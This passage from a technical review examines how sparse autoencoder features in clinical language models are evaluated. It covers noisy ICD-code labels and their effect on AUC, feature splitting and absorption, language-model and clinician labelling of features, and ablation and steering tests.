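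Diagnosis codes can omit most of the allergies recorded in clinical notes. The notes record at least one allergen for 169,595 stays, but only 2,211 stays have one of the 36 allergy codes in the hospital's table, or about 1.3% as many. If researchers used the codes as labels, nearly every note that mentions a penicillin allergy would count as a negative example.

The medical history table also records whether a condition belongs to the patient or a relative, and whether it is current or past. With these labels, researchers could check whether a heart failure feature distinguishes "mother died of heart failure" from the patient's own diagnosis, which they cannot do with ICD codes for the stay. They would still be comparing one language model's reading of a note with another's, and both models could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

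## How coding errors and mismatched concepts distort a feature's score

A feature can score poorly against a diagnosis code because the feature is bad, because the code is wrong, or because the two describe different things. A coding error can also raise the score if the feature responds to the same wording that misled the coder. Whether coding errors raise or lower the score depends on whether they are related to the feature.

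### Errors unrelated to the feature

Suppose 200 of 1,000 discharge summaries describe acute kidney injury. The coders recorded it for 130 of them, missed the other 70, and gave the code to 10 patients who did not have it.

| | Kidney injury code | No code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| No kidney injury | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

If 200 notes describe kidney injury but only 130 of them have the diagnosis code for it, a feature that fires on exactly those 200 notes has a precision (positive predictive value against the code) of 0.65. The 70 notes without the code count as false positives, even though the feature was right to fire on them.

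The effect on AUC depends on two properties of the code. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 130/140 = 0.929. Its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of uncoded notes that really do not describe kidney injury, is 790/860 = 0.919. AUC compares a random coded note with a random uncoded one. Let *A* be the feature's true AUC, the one it would have if every code were correct. There are four possible pairs:

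| Coded note | Uncoded note | Probability of this pair | Chance that the coded note scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | No injury | PPV × NPV | *A* |
| No injury | Injury | (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV) | 1 − *A* |
| Injury | Injury | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| No injury | No injury | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 0.5 |

The observed AUC is the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities. After subtracting 0.5 from every entry in that column, the bottom two rows contribute nothing, and the top two give

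observed AUC − 0.5 = [PPV × NPV − (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV)] × (*A* − 0.5)

The bracket simplifies to PPV + NPV − 1, so

observed AUC − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

In the kidney example, the factor is 0.929 + 0.919 − 1, or 0.847 when calculated from the unrounded values. A perfect feature therefore has an AUC of 0.5 + 0.847 × 0.5, or about 0.92, against the code. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves the same relation, with α for 1 − PPV and β for 1 − NPV.

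The formula holds only if the coding errors are unrelated to the feature's score. The 70 patients the coders missed must have scores like those of the other 130 with kidney injury, and the 10 with false codes must have scores like those of the other 790 without it.

Under that condition, coding errors shrink every feature's AUC toward 0.5 by the same factor and leave the order of the features unchanged. With enough notes, a researcher who picks the feature with the highest AUC for the code will also pick the best one for the disease. But the gaps between features are 15% smaller, so finding the best one takes about 40% more notes. A researcher who knows the code's predictive values can also reverse the formula to estimate the true AUC. An observed AUC of 0.85 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.5 + 0.35/0.847 = 0.91.

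AUCs for different diseases are harder to compare, because coding errors make AUC depend on how common each disease is, which it would not with correct labels. Suppose coders make the same kinds of errors with a rarer disease, missing 35% of the patients who have it and giving the code to 1.25% of those who don't. If 1,000 of 100,000 notes describe the disease, the coders assign about 650 correct codes and 1,240 false ones. The PPV falls to 34%, and a feature that identifies the disease perfectly has an AUC of only 0.67.

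Missed codes distort a feature's score similarly when a condition is common. By Schwethelm and colleagues' counts, more than half of the MIMIC-IV notes without an allergy code record an allergy. A perfect allergy feature would score about 0.72 against those codes, even if every assigned code were correct.

F1 doesn't preserve the order of features in the same way. Suppose feature A fires on all 200 kidney injury notes and 80 others, while feature B fires on 140 of the 200 and no others.

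| | True AUC | AUC against code | True F1 | F1 against code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Feature B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

AUC ranks A first with either set of labels, but F1 calculated against the code wrongly ranks B first. Menon and colleagues present evidence that AUC and balanced error (the average of the false positive and false negative rates) are essentially the only measures that researchers can optimise on faulty labels without knowing the error rates.

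Coding errors may also affect the comparison between a feature and a linear probe. The dictionary learns its features without codes, but researchers train the probe on them, usually with logistic regression. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that with many common loss functions, including logistic loss, the best model for faulty labels may differ from the best model for correct ones. According to Menon and colleagues, a sufficiently flexible model avoids this problem, but a linear probe is not very flexible. Errors in the codes could therefore weaken the probe and make the gap between it and a single feature look smaller than it really is.

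### Errors that the feature shares

Coding errors often depend on how the physician wrote the note, and so do feature activations. Suppose the hospital's software inserts the line "AKI, monitored and treated" into the note when a physician ticks a box on a billing form, and coders assign the code for acute kidney injury (AKI) based only on this line. Physicians ticked the box for 130 of the 200 patients with AKI and, by mistake, for 10 patients without it. One feature detects AKI perfectly, and another detects only the inserted line.

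| | Precision against code | AUC against code | Precision against disease | AUC against disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury feature | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Billing line feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

A researcher who selects features by their AUC for the code would choose the billing line feature, which misses 70 patients with kidney injury.

The formula can help detect this problem. If the errors were unrelated to the features, no feature could have an AUC above 0.92 against this code, except by luck. A feature with a higher AUC probably shares some of the coders' errors, provided the estimates of PPV and NPV are accurate. A lower AUC does not rule out shared errors, because a feature can respond partly to the disease and partly to the billing line.

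Some errors depend on the patient's case but do little harm. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) lets the error rate vary from case to case and proves that, under certain conditions, the faulty labels still rank the cases in the right order. Roughly speaking, errors can be concentrated among borderline cases, such as patients whose creatinine rose only slightly, but two equally ill patients can't have different chances of receiving the code because only one's physician ticked a box. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which studies AUC with faulty labels, acknowledges that its simple error model does not cover arbitrary errors of this kind.

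### Coders and models use the same notes

Even codes that follow the notes exactly are a limited test of a feature. The coder derived them from the clinical record, and the language model processes part of the same record. Agreement between a feature and a code therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that the text predicts the code.

Suppose a patient's creatinine has been high for years because of chronic kidney disease. A physician who doesn't know this writes "acute kidney injury", the coder assigns the code, and the feature fires. The feature and the code agree, but the patient has no acute injury. A chart review might catch the mistake if the chart contains the older blood tests.

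Automated coding systems use this overlap. *Towards Automated ICD Coding Using Deep Learning* (2017) extracts the diagnoses physicians wrote in the summary and matches them to codes.

The choice of codes can make the overlap larger. *ShifaMind* (2026), a system that predicts 50 common ICD-10 codes from MIMIC-IV summaries, left out three codes that had little reliable evidence in the notes and had produced F1 scores near zero in early experiments. Two of them record where an injury happened, and the third records contact with COVID-19. *ShifaMind* replaced them with codes for high potassium, low potassium and a raised white cell count. This substitution is sensible for a coding system, but in a test of features it would raise the average score without any feature improving.

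*Improving ICD coding using Chapter based Named Entities and Attentional Models* (2024) points out that some MIMIC-III discharge summaries contain no words associated with a code assigned to the stay. A feature that correctly does not activate on such a summary is scored as missing the diagnosis.

Codes from later stays are less circular because the coders had new documents to work from. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on representations of radiology reports, CT scans and laboratory results, then tested the features against diagnoses first coded one to four years after the scan. But they warn that hospitals may enter these codes late. If a patient already had the disease at the time of the scan and received the code two years later, a feature that detects the existing disease seems to predict a future one.

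### One code for thousands of tokens

A diagnosis code applies to the whole stay, so it can't show whether a feature fired on the right tokens. Suppose a feature fires on ten tokens in each of 100 notes, all with a kidney injury code. One of the ten is "AKI" and the other nine are parts of dates. The feature's precision is 100% when measured by note but only 10% when measured by token.

Two different features can also get identical scores. One might fire on "creatinine" and another on "saline", which physicians often give to patients with kidney injury. If both words appear in the same notes, no stay-level analysis can determine which feature represents kidney injury.

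A feature's score also depends on how researchers reduce its activations across a note to one number. If they use the highest activation, a single stray firing can make the whole note count as positive, and longer notes offer more chances for one. A feature that fires at random on one token in 5,000 will fire at least once in 39% of notes with 2,500 tokens and in 86% of notes with 10,000 tokens. Very ill patients tend to have longer notes and more diagnoses, so this meaningless feature would score above chance for many codes. Using the average activation reduces the effect of stray firings, but it also reduces the effect of correct firings that are brief.

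To check where a feature fires, researchers need labels for words or phrases. The text that Cheng and colleagues' coders highlighted in 302 charts can serve as these labels. But where the coders marked only enough text to justify a code, a feature may correctly fire on a passage they left unmarked.

### Concepts without a matching code

A feature can represent something clear and medically useful that no diagnosis code is meant to record. These invented lines come from patients whose notes do not otherwise mention kidney injury:

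| Mismatch | Line in the note | What a feature may represent | What the coder records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No evidence of acute kidney injury." | Mentions of kidney injury | No kidney injury code |
| Family history | "Father was on dialysis for kidney failure." | Kidney failure in anyone | At most a family history code |
| Past illness | "AKI after hip surgery in 2019, fully recovered." | Kidney injury at any time | No code for current kidney injury |
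| Treatment without diagnosis | "Stopped ibuprofen, gave 2 L saline, creatinine back to 0.9." | Treatment of kidney injury | No kidney injury code unless a physician names it |
| Severity | "AKI, creatinine peaked at 6.1, dialysis on day 3." | Severe kidney injury | The same code as for a mild case |
| Social fact | "Daughter fills her pill box every Sunday." | Help with medication at home | Usually nothing |

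In the first four rows, the feature's firing counts as an error, even if it correctly detects what the text mentions. In the treatment row, the feature may be more accurate than the code, because the patient probably did have a mild kidney injury that nobody named.

The severity row produces the opposite error. A feature for severe kidney injury stays off for mild cases, so it seems to miss most patients with the code. A feature for the last row can't be scored meaningfully because there is no code to compare it with.

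None of these mismatches is random, so the formula for unrelated errors cannot correct them. Researchers can reduce some of them by labelling the text directly. *ShifaMind* uses NegEx, a program that looks for words such as "no" and "denies" near a medical term, to decide which concepts apply to a note, with an average of 24.7 per note. These labels handle simple negation better than codes do, but they come from the note, so they support claims about the text and not about the patient.

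Removing the past medical history section from a note would remove some relevant diagnoses along with the irrelevant ones. *Improving ICD coding using Chapter based Named Entities and Attentional Models* argues that past medical history has nothing to do with the current admission and can lead a model to predict the wrong codes. This is true of the kidney injury in 2019, but often not of chronic diseases such as diabetes and heart failure, which physicians list in the same section and still have to treat during the stay.

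### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder need not learn a single, separate feature for each concept, although we have assumed so far that it does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies two ways in which features can fail to match concepts.

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". A kidney injury feature could similarly split by wording. Suppose 100 of the 200 notes say "AKI", 60 say "acute renal failure" and 40 say "acute kidney injury", and each phrase has its own feature. The three features together would identify every case, but the best single feature has a true AUC of 0.75 and an AUC of 0.71 against the faulty code.

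Chanin and colleagues detected splitting by training a small classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. The same test would work with diagnosis codes, but a gain in F1 could also come from a feature that correlates with the coders' errors.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on certain cases because a more specific feature has taken over its role. It can happen whenever one concept always implies another. Acute tubular necrosis, for example, is a form of acute kidney injury. Suppose the model represents general kidney injury as direction *u* and tubular necrosis as direction *v*, both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "ATN" then produces the activation *u* + *v*. A dictionary can represent it in two ways:

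- It can use one feature for *u* and one for *v*, each with strength 1. The sparsity penalty is 2λ.
- It can use a single feature whose direction is halfway between *u* and *v*, with strength √2. The penalty is about 1.41λ.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the activation for "ATN" (acute tubular necrosis) exactly by using a general kidney injury feature together with an ATN feature, or by using a single ATN feature that also covers the general concept. Training favours the single feature because it has a lower sparsity penalty. The general feature still fires on other mentions of kidney injury but not on "ATN".

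Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing whenever both were present.

The same pattern appeared in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to detect words that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" a separate feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling, which shows that this component had been supplying the first-letter information in place of the general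 feature.

Absorption could give a kidney injury feature a misleading score. Suppose 40 of the 200 notes mention only "ATN", and the general feature fires on the other 160. It misses 20% of the cases, including some of the most seriously ill patients. Against a perfectly accurate code for tubular necrosis, its AUC would be 0.42, below chance, although every patient with tubular necrosis has kidney injury. In practice, a long summary often contains both the general and the specific term, so the general feature may still fire.

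Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. Researchers who enlarge a dictionary to find rare diseases may therefore make its general features less reliable. The tests concerned the first letters of words, so the rates may not apply to clinical notes. But absorption arises when one concept implies another, and in the ICD hierarchy each specific diagnosis implies a broader one.

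Training can force features to match concepts. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary autoencoder, then use labels to assign each concept in a chosen list to its own feature. Thousands of other features remain free to reconstruct the rest of the activation. They tested the method on GPT-2, a small, old language model, with six kinds of fact from invented biographies, such as birth date and university. When they switched off the feature for one kind of fact and turned on another, the model changed its answer accordingly in 94.8% of cases.

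Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from their training and does not necessarily reflect how the model itself organises the concepts. If diagnosis codes were the labels, training would also reward a kidney injury feature for reproducing the coders' errors, including any reliance on a billing line.

### What chapters repair and what they hide

Grouping codes into chapters removes errors between codes in the same chapter. If a coder records unspecified kidney injury instead of tubular necrosis, the chapter is still correct. Chapters also have more notes than individual codes, which makes the AUCs more stable.

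In Chanin and colleagues' experiments on absorption, specific features absorbed the general one, which then failed to fire. A single feature for a whole chapter should therefore be especially vulnerable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe absorption the wrong way round, as broad features absorbing narrower ones, and they give it as another reason for using chapters because they believe it mostly affects narrow concepts. Their chapter directions are still better protected than a single feature, because they combine all the features that differ between chapters, including the specific ones that have absorbed part of the general concept.

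A feature's AUC for a chapter also doesn't show which disease the feature represents. If one disease accounts for 60% of a chapter's notes and never appears elsewhere, a feature that identifies that disease perfectly has an AUC of 0.80 for the chapter. That is within the range Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for their best features, so an AUC of this size doesn't show that a feature represents the whole chapter.

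A feature that detects kidney injury perfectly can still score poorly when researchers use only the primary code, because kidney injury is often a complication of another illness. Suppose 60 of 1,000 notes belong to the genitourinary chapter, and 30 of these describe kidney injury. Another 170 kidney injury notes belong to other chapters, such as circulatory or infectious disease. The feature would have an AUC of only 0.66 for the genitourinary chapter, even if the coders made no mistakes.

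### Controls that separate the causes

Researchers can test whether a feature depends on the diagnosis list by deleting that section from the notes used for scoring, then scoring the feature again. *Towards Semi-Structured Automatic ICD Coding via Tree-based Contrastive Learning* (2023) hides and shuffles sections while training a coding system, so that the discharge diagnoses don't always determine the predicted codes. But it uses the complete notes for the final predictions, so its final scores don't measure how well the system works without the list.

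A stricter version keeps only information available at admission. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) keeps only the sections of MIMIC-III summaries that researchers and clinicians identified as containing such information. This removes the diagnosis list and the account of the stay. The remaining text does not fully recreate an admission note, because a physician who already knew the diagnosis may have chosen details that fit it.

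Researchers also need to mask disease names, abbreviations and synonyms in the rest of the note, but the mask itself can reveal the diagnosis. If they replace "AKI" with a placeholder only in notes about kidney injury, a feature can detect the placeholder. Masking all disease names in all notes reduces this risk. A feature that keeps its AUC after masking does not depend on the name, although it may still depend on a drug or a laboratory test.

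Neither control removes differences between wards. Suppose 70% of the notes with a kidney injury code come from intensive care, compared with 20% of the notes without it. A feature that detects only the intensive care template would have an AUC of 0.75. Researchers can check for this by comparing each coded note with uncoded notes of similar length from the same department, which would lower this feature's AUC to 0.5. Matching can also remove some of the real signal, since patients are in intensive care partly because of their disease. A drop in score after matching is therefore weaker evidence against a feature than a high score is for it.

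Holland and colleagues used a statistical adjustment for a similar purpose. The adjustment weakened associations known to reflect general illness, while some associations with specific diseases remained. Such an adjustment can only account for differences the researchers measured.

The most informative control is to have clinicians review the notes on which the feature and the code disagree. The perfect kidney injury feature disagrees with the code on 80 notes, firing on 70 without the code and staying off on 10 with it. Reviewers can sort these notes into missed codes, false codes, negations, past illnesses and real errors by the feature. As in other chart reviews, they should not know whether the feature or the code was positive.

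Reviewers also need to read a sample of notes on which the feature and the code agree. The billing line feature always matches the code, but in 80 notes both are wrong about the disease. If reviewers correct labels only where the feature and the code disagree, they will find the errors that lower a good feature's score but miss the errors that raise a bad one's.

Some disagreements between features and codes will remain unresolved. *Biomarkers for early diagnosis of AKI in the ICU* describes the same difficulty with new tests for kidney injury, which researchers compare with creatinine even though creatinine can be normal while the kidneys are failing. If a new test is positive and creatinine is normal, the test may be wrong or may have detected a real injury. The same is true of a feature that fires when there is neither a code nor a rise in creatinine, and the note may not contain enough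 information to decide which.

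## Clinicians and language models as judges of features

Researchers can also judge a feature without diagnosis codes, from the text that activates it. They usually collect the passages where the feature is most active and ask a person or a language model to name what the passages have in common. They should then check whether the name predicts where the feature is active in new text, because a name can fit these passages but few others where the feature is active.

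### Naming a feature and testing the name

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, carried out the whole procedure on a medical search system. The system turns each question and each passage into one vector and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The features therefore describe whole passages rather than single tokens. The texts come from medical literature and websites, not patients' notes.

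For each feature, the researchers gave MedGemma, a small medical language model, the five passages and five questions on which the feature fired most strongly, plus two passages on which it did not fire. MedGemma wrote a topic label, a short description and some keywords. In a separate step, the same model used only this description to estimate the probability that the feature would fire on a new passage. The researchers excluded every article used for naming from this test, so near-duplicates could not inflate the result.

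The correlation between these estimates and the actual firing averaged 0.44 on the collection used for training and 0.23–0.33 on five other collections. These results are clearly better than chance, which would give 0, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. A plain list of distinctive words from the same texts also scored 0.44, so the written descriptions added almost nothing beyond the vocabulary on this test.

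Five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the researchers' company, then made the same kind of prediction for 30 features, with one passage per feature. Their averaged answers were correct for 27, with an AUC of 0.92. But the researchers had drawn these features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and their main dictionaries have 3,072 features. The result therefore shows that clinicians can use a good description, but it doesn't establish that a typical description is good.

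### Why the strongest passages flatter a feature

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 passages. The ten on which it fires most strongly all describe heart failure, but only 3,000 of the others do. Anyone who reads just those ten will call it a heart failure feature, and that name will be wrong for about 70% of the passages.

Bouchacourt and Brison give a likely example of a label that is too narrow. A feature that MedGemma named "pandemic impact" fires on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life. Perhaps the feature responds to the impact of any condition, and the passages that activated it most strongly happened to be about a pandemic.

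A feature's strongest tokens also become less similar to each other as more of them are included. For the L1 features of Wu and colleagues, the average similarity in meaning fell from 0.31 for the top two tokens to 0.27 for the top ten. Ten tokens are a tiny sample of all those that activate a common feature, so the similarity across all of them may be much lower.

Judging a feature by its strongest activations is especially misleading in hospital notes, because physicians copy text between notes. A feature's ten strongest passages may be ten copies of one paragraph about one patient, which makes the feature look consistent. A fairer sample would include strong, medium and weak activations from different patients, along with similar passages that don't activate the feature.

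### Finding the odd one out

In *DILA*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) built an ICD-9 coding system around a sparse autoencoder and wanted to use a language model to identify interpretable features. They first asked it whether a feature's passages shared a medical theme, but the answer was yes every time.

The researchers switched to an odd-one-out test. The judge sees four short pieces of text on which the feature fires strongly and one random piece on which it does not, and has to pick the random one. A random guess is right 20% of the time. A licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee took the test for 100 randomly chosen features, and so did OpenBioLLM, a medical language model with 70 billion parameters. For comparison, the judges also judged units from an ordinary coding model's attention layer and sets of text that the researchers picked at random.

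| Source of the text | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 67% | 69% | 59% |
| Ordinary units | 43% | 42% | 34% |
| Random text | 23% | 19% | 27% |

These percentages include lucky guesses. If the experts recognised a share *q* of the features and guessed on the rest, they would get *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) of them right. An average score of 68% then gives *q* = 60%. The language model passed 3,524 of the dictionary's 6,088 active features, and the paper counts all 3,524 as identified. Allowing for guesses in the same way reduces that number to about 2,900.

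In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu and colleagues gave the same test to two of their collaborators, a licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee. They added random directions in the language model's activations as a harder control.

| Method | Experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SPINE features | 56% | 44% |
| L1 features | 49% | 46% |
| The model's own neurons | 45% | 39% |
| Random directions | 44% | 39% |

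The random directions do surprisingly well. A trained language model gives similar activations to similar words in similar contexts, so the strongest tokens along almost any direction will have something in common. Much of what makes a feature look meaningful may therefore come from the language model rather than the autoencoder. The random text in *DILA* could not show this because it was not selected using any direction.

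The autoencoder itself contributes little in *Beyond Label Attention*. If each of the experts' figures comes from 100 judgments, the difference between two figures has a margin of error of about 14 points, so even SPINE's 12-point lead could be due to chance. The gap of five to seven points in the language model's judgments is more reliable because the model judged thousands of features.

The gap in *DILA* is much larger, about 25 points over ordinary units, and chance does not explain it. But that autoencoder was also trained on the coding task, so the result may not carry over to dictionaries trained only to reconstruct activations. Parts of the test may also have been too easy. One printed set of random text still contains padding tokens, and if padding was sometimes the odd one out, a judge could spot it without medical knowledge.

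A feature can pass the test and still be given the wrong name. In *DILA*, the experts also read the language model's summaries of 59 features, apparently the 59 of the original 100 that it had passed. One expert agreed with 83% of the summaries and the other with 92%, so about half of the 100 sampled features had a name that an expert accepted. The experts saw the same text that the language model had summarised, so they checked whether the summaries fit that text, not whether the names would predict anything new.

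Two of the rejected summaries were for features that fired on specific strings or procedures. One feature fired on above-knee amputations, but its summary was only "knee amputation". The other fired on the fragment "ig ris", which the language model interpreted as insulin glargine injections without any evidence in the text. Passages where a feature like this fires are easy to tell apart from random text because the same string keeps appearing, even if nobody knows what the string means.

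The experts also chose which of two sets of ICD codes the coding system associated with a feature. They were right for 73% and 69% of the features, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues found that many of the mistakes came from strange associations in the system, such as a link between the code for athlete's foot and a feature for ovarian cancer. In those cases the feature had a clear meaning, and the experts' "wrong" answers revealed a fault in how the system used it.

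### Three runs of one labelling model

Mu and Chen labelled their features with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google language model. For each feature, they gave the model the ten passages that activated it most strongly. The model wrote a description, put the feature in a category such as "clinical" or "formatting", and marked whether the concept was related to death within 30 days. It also supplied five medical search terms. A program looked these up in an ICD-10-CM database, and the model could assign only codes that the search had found.

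This restriction stops the language model from inventing codes, but the model can still choose a wrong one, as three features from their own list of influential concepts show.

| Description | Example passage | Assigned codes | Meaning of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening or new symptoms | "worsening pain", next to a fever threshold and "drainage" | J44.1, G70.01 | Flare-ups of chronic obstructive lung disease (COPD) and of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease |
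| Soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | "soft, nt, nd, normal" | R19.1 | Abnormal bowel sounds |
| The lung, particularly lung cancer | "lung sounds very diminished" | I27.23, J60–J70 | High blood pressure in the lungs due to lung disease; lung diseases from external agents |

The passage about worsening pain looks like a standard instruction on when to call the doctor after going home. But Mu and Chen call this feature "COPD exacerbation" in their main results. Both of its codes have "exacerbation" in their official titles, so the keyword search may have produced the match.

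The prompt also required the language model to supply medical search terms for features that responded only to formatting, using whatever medical context was visible. Some of the 48–58% of features that received an ICD-10 code may therefore respond only to formatting.

Mu and Chen ran the labelling three times and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. For one ClinicalBERT dictionary, about 79.2% of the features received the label "mortality-related", and all three runs agreed on 87.5% of the features. When the runs split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between two runs is

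0.875 + 0.125 / 3 = 0.917

Two runs that assigned the label at random, but equally often, would agree on 0.792² + 0.208² = 0.671 of the features. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the runs achieved:

(0.917 − 0.671) / (1 − 0.671) = 0.75

Across all dictionaries, kappa was 0.71–0.75 for the mortality label and 0.75–0.81 for whether a feature was an artifact, i.e. responded to formatting or de-identification marks. Mu and Chen do not report how often the runs agreed on a feature's description or its ICD codes.

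High agreement between runs would not show that the labels are accurate. Suppose the language model mislabels 10% of features in each run. If the mistakes occur independently in each run, all three runs will mislabel the same feature only 0.1% of the time. But if the same passages produce the same mistakes every time, all three runs will mislabel the same 10% of features and agree perfectly. Mu and Chen used the same language model, prompt and ten passages in every run, so repeated mistakes are likely.

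Mu and Chen suppress a feature in CAST only if all three runs of the language model label it an artifact unrelated to mortality. This protects against occasional errors but not against a consistent misreading. The model may also be biased towards labelling features as clinically relevant. It labelled 71–80% of them mortality-related, and its prompt included the fact that the system predicts mortality. Mu and Chen acknowledge that labels from clinicians would be a stronger check. If clinicians labelled even a few hundred randomly chosen features without seeing the automatic labels, their labels could be used to estimate the model's error rate, which repeated runs can't measure.

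### Which answers clinicians prefer

Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked clinicians to judge a model's answers instead of its features. They took 38 musculoskeletal cases from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing language models. Qwen3.5-27B answered each case three times, once with no assigned role, once as a matching specialist, and once as a specialist from another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student each compared all three pairs of answers per case, without knowing which prompt had produced which answer, and could declare a tie. They made 228 judgments in total.

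For each answer, the researchers calculated how strongly the activations pointed along the musculoskeletal chapter direction, compared with the average for all 17 chapters. They predicted in advance that the raters would prefer the answer with the higher value. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Preferred answer | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| No role or other specialty | No role, 50 to 20 | 64.3% |
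| Matching or other specialty | Matching specialty, 36 to 24 | 53.3% |
| No role or matching specialty | No role, 41 to 23 | 48.4% |
| All | | 55.7% |

Overall agreement was 55.7%, which is not clearly different from guessing (*p* = 0.13). Agreement was 66% in the half of the pairs with the largest differences in activation, and 76% in the top quarter (*p* = 0.0003). The paper's introduction gives only the 76% figure.

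That quarter has about 50 judgments, but they are not independent because both raters judged the same pairs. If the raters always agreed, there would be only about 25 independent results, and *p* would be about 0.015. The rise from 56% to 76% is consistent with a weak but real signal, but the test needs repeating with more cases and raters.

A simple rule based on the prompt, always rejecting the answer from the wrong specialty, would match 86 of the raters' 130 preferences in the first two comparisons (66%). The activation measure matches 77 (59%). The researchers still argue that the activations, not the prompts, predict the preferences, because agreement rises with the activation gap within each type of comparison.

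Even a strong result would be weak evidence about any single feature, because the chapter direction combines many features and the raters never saw a feature or the passages that activate it. An answer that stays on bones and joints will use more musculoskeletal vocabulary, which probably raises the activation measure. An orthopaedic surgeon may also prefer that answer because it is on topic. The preference doesn't show that the activations made the answer better, or that the advice was medically correct.

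### Features from an untrained network

Comparing features with random directions tests the autoencoder but keeps the trained model. A stricter control replaces that model with an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network's features look equally meaningful, the apparent meaning comes from the data or the scoring method, not from anything the model learned.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tried this with CT and MRI images. They trained autoencoders on the activations of three networks: BiomedParse, a medical image model; DINOv3, a general-purpose image model; and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They scored each feature by how consistently the same few organs appeared in the ten images that activated it most strongly. The table shows how the average score of the ten best features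 ranged across 32 autoencoder settings for each network.

| Network | Explained variance | Organ score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.356–0.714 |
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.036–0.394 |
| Untrained BiomedParse | 0.587–0.915 | 0.038–0.202 |

An autoencoder can reconstruct the activations of an untrained network very well, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are meaningful. Measuring how well the features identified anatomy was more useful. The untrained network's features reached an AUC of 0.61–0.65, compared with about 0.91 for the full activations of either trained model.

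The untrained network's organ scores overlap with BiomedParse's, although Wesp and colleagues write that they fall well below those of both trained models. A comparison at matching settings might still show a consistent gap. The scores may also be too high for all three networks, because the 909,873 images come from only 1,844 scans. The ten images that activate a feature most strongly could be neighbouring slices from one patient, which naturally show the same organs.

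Wesp and colleagues also had a larger version of MedGemma name the 100 highest-scoring features of each trained model. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same images and five descriptions to choose from. It chose the right one for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. They did not run this test on the untrained network, so we don't know how many of its features would have received convincing names.

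Neither Wu and colleagues nor Mu and Chen tested an untrained language model on clinical notes. Such a model might do fairly well at the odd-one-out test, because it can give the word "amputation" similar activations wherever it appears without having learned anything about medicine. It would be much less likely to have a feature that fires on both "CHF" and "weak heart muscle", so passages that describe the same condition in different words would make a better test.

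## Experiments that remove or strengthen features

A feature can have a high AUC for a diagnosis code and a convincing name but no effect on the language model's output. The AUC and the name describe only when the feature fires. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers remove it (ablation) or strengthen it (steering) and check whether the output changes.

### Why a matching feature may do nothing

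Ablation subtracts a feature's contribution from the activation:

*x̃* = *x* − *fᵢdᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* fires, and *dᵢ* is its direction. Mu and Chen's CAST applies the same subtraction during fine-tuning.

In the earlier toy example, the token "creatinine" had the activation (−1.1, 1.7), and the kidney injury feature fired on it with strength 2.02 and direction (−0.6, 0.8). Ablating the feature changes the activation to (0.112, 0.084). Suppose the model computes each output as a weighted sum of the activation's two numbers. An output with weights (−0.6, 0.8) falls from 2.02 to 0. An output with weights (0.8, 0.6) stays at 0.14, because its weights are at right angles to the feature's direction. The feature's AUC against a kidney injury code would be the same whichever output the model had.

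Steering adds a direction *v*, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength α:

*x′* = *x* + α*v* / ‖*v*‖

Ablation tests whether the output for a particular note depended on the feature, while steering tests whether the later layers respond to the feature's direction. The two tests can give different results. If a note mentions kidney failure in 20 places, ablating the feature at one of them may change nothing even though the model uses it. The same can happen if several features carry the same information and only one is removed. A strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so a steering experiment needs random directions for comparison.

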